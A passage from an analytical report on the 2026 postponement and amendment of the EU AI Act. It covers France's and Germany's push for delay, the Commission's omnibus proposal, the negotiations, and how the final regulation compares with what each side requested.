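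If the November tool rejects an applicant in 2029, the applicant can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law. But the tool's maker may never have done the checks the Act was meant to require, so evidence of bias could be harder to find.

The original Act already contained this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, so both tools would have had to comply under the old date. The postponement extended the exemption to hiring tools and other Annex III systems that first go on sale in the 16 months after that date, so those systems may never have to comply.

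Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, illustrated this point with the example of hiring software in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it gave companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

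Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they first went on sale. A ranking tool made for a state employment agency therefore has a final deadline, while one made for private recruiters has none.

Vranken's prediction depends on how often companies redesign their products and on what regulators count as a significant change. Many hiring tools now run on another company's general-purpose model, which the tools' makers may replace every year. If regulators count a new model as a significant change, most exemptions will be short. Otherwise, a tool could stay exempt for as long as it is on sale. The rule also gives makers a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would reduce bias.

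A court ruling or guidance from the Commission could settle the meaning. Counting the exempt systems would be harder. Authorities would need to survey the market, because makers do not have to enter these systems in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

Poland's plan to suspend penalties would have avoided this problem. The duties would have started on time, so a tool launched in November 2026 would have had to meet them, even if its maker faced no fine at first. The suspension would have helped companies afraid of penalties, but not those waiting for a standard to learn how to comply.

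### European companies or American ones?

Both sides claimed to be defending Europe's interests. The chief executives said that complex rules held back European champions. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quoted Vranken as saying that the Commission's pursuit of deregulation favoured "Big Tech's corporate interests".

American companies wanted more time. The lobby group CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, told the Commission in June that the August deadline for general-purpose models was too early. The 13 associations and alliances at the round table Poland held before writing its paper included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, but also BusinessEurope and an alliance of small European digital companies. According to Soares, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated that 69% of the Commission's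 meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. This suggests that business had better access than its critics, but not that American companies had better access than European ones.

The EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. A delay would have helped mostly American developers, since by Draghi's count the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024 and the EU three. A smaller company such as Mistral might still have gained more relative to its size.

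The high-risk rules cover a much wider range of companies, including European manufacturers, banks and software firms. Personio, a German company that sells personnel software, signed the chief executives' letter. Draghi said European firms hold more than half of the world market in industrial automation, so they have a lot at stake when AI goes into machinery. But American companies also sell high-risk systems in Europe, and they get the same extra time.

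Draghi's evidence that EU rules hurt European firms more than American ones came from the General Data Protection Regulation, which he said had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with their American peers. The same gap may not hold for the AI Act, which applies to every company selling in the EU, wherever it is based. A breakdown of high-risk systems by the provider's home country, with compliance costs by company size, would show who gained most from the delay. Until one exists, the claim that the delay mainly served American companies is better supported for the general-purpose duties, which were not postponed, than for the postponed high-risk duties.

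## What France asked for after Chappaz and what became law

On 18 November 2025, six weeks after Chappaz left office, France openly asked for a delay at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Macron said, "we ask for a 12-month postponement of compliance for high-risk AI systems", the news site CryptoRank reported. Earlier that day, Le Hénanff had told the summit that France and Germany both supported a one-year delay (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*).

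### The Berlin summit

Le Hénanff argued that the Act came with "too many uncertainties". She said these were slowing innovation and that Europe could not let this happen while the United States and China led the AI race (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Macron added that Europe should use the extra time to speed up its innovation agenda.

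The complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, since the harmonised standards were still missing. But a delay helps only if someone finishes the standards in the meantime. Poland had made the delay conditional on that, but neither Macron nor Le Hénanff is known to have done so. The race with the United States and China is a weaker reason for this delay, because the high-risk rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU.

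France had gone well beyond anything Chappaz is known to have said. She had asked for uniform and innovation-friendly application, and the Toulon agenda of August 2025 had promised a proposal for simpler rules, but neither had mentioned later dates. The tone had changed too. Six months before the summit, Chappaz had written that an AI system must both work and be just. At the summit, Aline Blankertz, an economist at an anti-monopoly organisation, heard "First innovate, then regulate" at every opportunity, including in the closing speeches by Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz (Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*).

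Other parts of Chappaz's policy continued. heise online's *European Digital Summit* reports that Roland Lescure, the economy minister and Le Hénanff's superior, emphasized enforcing the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets more than his German counterpart did. Chappaz had been just as firm about those laws. Mistral and the German software company SAP announced a joint "sovereign AI stack", and both governments promised to choose it over American products, the kind of public purchasing Cédric O would later call for.

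The Berlin statements probably did not cause the postponement. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft did not change the AI Act's dates. By the time of the summit, a leaked draft postponed the rules for systems such as CV-sorting software to December 2027. France may have pressed for this in private, but the change was already in the draft when Macron and Le Hénanff publicly backed it. Spain and the Netherlands, however, still thought a delay would weaken the Act's safeguards before they had a chance to work, according to CADE.

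### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus on AI the next day, 19 November. Under the proposal, the duties for Annex III systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other aids were available, as a document circulated by the Council of the EU explains. This was different from simply adding 12 months. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that enough aids were available, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 April 2027. If the standards had stayed unfinished, the duties would have begun anyway in December 2027.

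This was close to what Poland had suggested in June. It tied the delay to the main reason for it, but companies would have known their deadline only six months ahead, and the Commission would have decided when those six months started.

The proposal also changed the duties themselves. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists the main changes. Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, could use the same shorter technical documentation as smaller firms and would get the same gentler treatment on fines. Companies would no longer have a general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and the Commission and governments would promote such knowledge instead. Providers would have more freedom in how they monitor their products after sale.

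The Commission also wanted to let makers and users of all AI systems process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. For example, to find out whether a hiring tool rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often, its maker needs to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which data-protection law makes hard to use.

Armangau collected the first reactions in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Agustín Reyna, the head of BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The technology lobby group CCIA welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for the heaviest duties on general-purpose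 models.

CCIA's complaint weakens Reyna's "almost exclusive" claim, because the Commission had left unchanged a threshold that matters most to the largest model developers, who are mostly American. Reyna was also judging the wider Digital Omnibus, which included a separate bill on data protection. Norwood's warning applies more directly to the AI Act, since a delay would give lenders and their suppliers more time before they had to check for bias.

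### France's attempt to split the bill

On 23 January 2026, MLex reported that the French government was looking for allies to split the proposal into two bills, one for the urgent postponement and one for the remaining amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*). If the proposal stayed whole, negotiators had to agree on all of it before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. With a separate bill, they could take longer over the amendments and make deeper changes.

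This is better evidence of French aims than the speeches in Berlin, where France asked for more time. By January the government also wanted more far-reaching changes to the law, although it is not known which duties it hoped to change. EDRi and its allies had feared this sequence, a delay and then a rewriting of the rules, in July 2025.

Other governments doubted that a split was the best approach, though their reasons are not public. Parliament and the Council kept the postponement and the amendments in one regulation. One risk of a split for France was that Parliament would feel little pressure to pass the second bill once the August deadline had gone.

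### Fixed dates and the dispute over products

Parliament's lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, who had said in 2025 that companies needed to know what they had to comply with. Both wanted fixed dates that the Commission could not bring forward, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*. The Council agreed, and by April the two sides had settled on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

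Negotiators met for 12 hours on 28 and 29 April but did not reach a deal (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). They disagreed about AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Annex I of the Act lists these laws in two sections. Products in Section A must meet the Act's full high-risk requirements as well as their own safety law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the rest have to be incorporated into each product's safety law. Parliament wanted to move products from Section A to Section B, and the Council resisted.

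Merz had backed looser rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". DigitalEurope, an industry lobby group, estimated unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's work on the original Act, objected that a complete move would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". A company that puts AI into both toys and lifts would then have to follow two versions of the same requirements.

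The failure meant that without a deal, the old date of 2 August 2026 would stand. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that companies that "did their homework" faced chaos. The risk was even greater for companies that had counted on the delay.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Köver (2026) describes it in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* as loosening the duties for industry. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). More than a quarter of the members who took part abstained, so the small number of votes against makes support look stronger than it was. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and it entered into force six days before the old deadline.

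### Objections from the French Senate

While the French government sought deeper reform, the Senate's European affairs committee warned against it. The committee's rapporteurs, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly and the Socialist Karine Daniel, set out their criticism in May in the French Senate's *Omnibus numérique européen* (2026). They accepted a postponement to fixed dates because companies needed legal certainty. But they saw the need to postpone as a partial failure of EU decision-making, and objected to rushing changes to the rules under pressure from the big platforms' lobbyists.

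They welcomed the relief for small mid-caps but opposed wider use of sensitive data, which they feared could lead to discrimination. A company cannot easily test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, but once it holds the data it can misuse them. The final law allows the processing of sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, which answers part of the objection.

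Their sharpest criticism concerned the separate bill on data, then still under negotiation. They urged the government to oppose a narrower definition of personal data because it could leave out data in which a code replaces a person's name. They also complained that the AI bill did not clarify copyright. In April the Senate had passed a bill under which courts would presume that AI developers had used cultural works, so authors would not have to prove it. Chappaz had tried to settle the same conflict through talks between developers and the cultural sector.

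The Senate paper wrongly dates the Commission's proposal to 11 November and wrongly states that only the ban on "nudification" tools survived the negotiations. The adopted law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The paper names France among the countries that had asked the Council for these bans, so the French government wanted at least one stricter rule as well as a delay and deeper simplification.

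### Requests and results

The table compares the main requests with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| Subject | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as hiring software | Macron and Le Hénanff: 12 months, to August 2027 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| AI in Annex I products | Macron: 12 months for high-risk systems in general | Duties apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned |
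| General-purpose AI models | Chief executives: two years | No postponement; the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | Commission: six more months to mark AI-generated content | Rules apply since 2 August 2026; systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 for the marking |
| Overlap with product-safety law | Parliament and Merz: looser rules for AI in regulated products | Machinery leaves the full high-risk regime; the Commission can limit overlaps for other products |
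| Small mid-caps | Commission: the reliefs that smaller firms have | Granted |
| Form of the law | France: separate bills for the delay and the amendments | One regulation |
| "Nudification" tools | France and others in the Council: a ban | Ban from December 2026 |

The delay for hiring software and other Annex III systems is four months longer than France had asked for in Berlin. It also gives companies more time to sell systems before the rules begin, so more systems will be exempt.

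The largest substantive change was for machinery. Manufacturers now mainly have to follow the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into that law. According to the explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the new provisions should apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets that date, a factory robot will face similar requirements under a different law, but a delay could leave a gap in those requirements.

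Legislators also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. Software that shortens the wait for a lift, unlike software that controls its brakes, might now fall outside the rules.

Under another change, the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include Mistral's chatbot. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including policing, border control and finance, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

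The ban on nudification tools covers systems that create intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A general image generator can stay on the market if its provider has adequate technical safeguards against such use.

### More time, but a better law?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU mostly gained time, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026. The standards are still unfinished, and the same standard is supposed to work in fields as different as healthcare and policing. Too few outside assessors are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. A provider that could not comply because there was no standard may still lack one when the new deadline arrives.

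The point about assessors is strong, because the amendment lets one assessor check a product under both the AI Act and the product's own safety law, but this helps only where such an assessor exists. Raposo's case is weaker on the standards. If they were only late, more time is part of the solution. Only the complaint that they try to cover too many fields is about the design of the law. "Cosmetic" also understates the change for machinery. Raposo does credit the nudification ban as a specific answer to a demonstrable problem.

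AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* introduces a joint analysis by several European campaign organisations, which argue that the amendment "should not have happened". They think the Commission should have worked on guidance, standards and enforcement before reopening a law whose main safeguards had not begun to apply. Raposo wanted a bolder reform, but also thinks working on the standards mattered more than changing the timetable.

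Enforcement of the rules that were not postponed has had a mixed start. In October 2026, critics faulted the Commission for its slow pace and limited resources, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk reported (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

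France has kept asking for simpler digital rules. On 17 July 2026, a week before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) called for "more ambition" in the talks on the remaining simplification packages, including the digital one. The two governments set up a working group to help conclude those talks quickly, and asked stakeholders and business organisations to report regularly on EU rules that still needed simplifying. They promised to maintain "relevant standards and policy goals".

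France and Germany also expected lighter burdens from the Digital Fitness Check, a review of the EU's existing digital laws that the Commission had launched alongside the omnibus. They did not name the AI Act or ask for another postponement in that passage. In the same declaration, they agreed that Inesia, the evaluation institute Chappaz had presented to deputies in March 2025, would share its expertise with a German counterpart.
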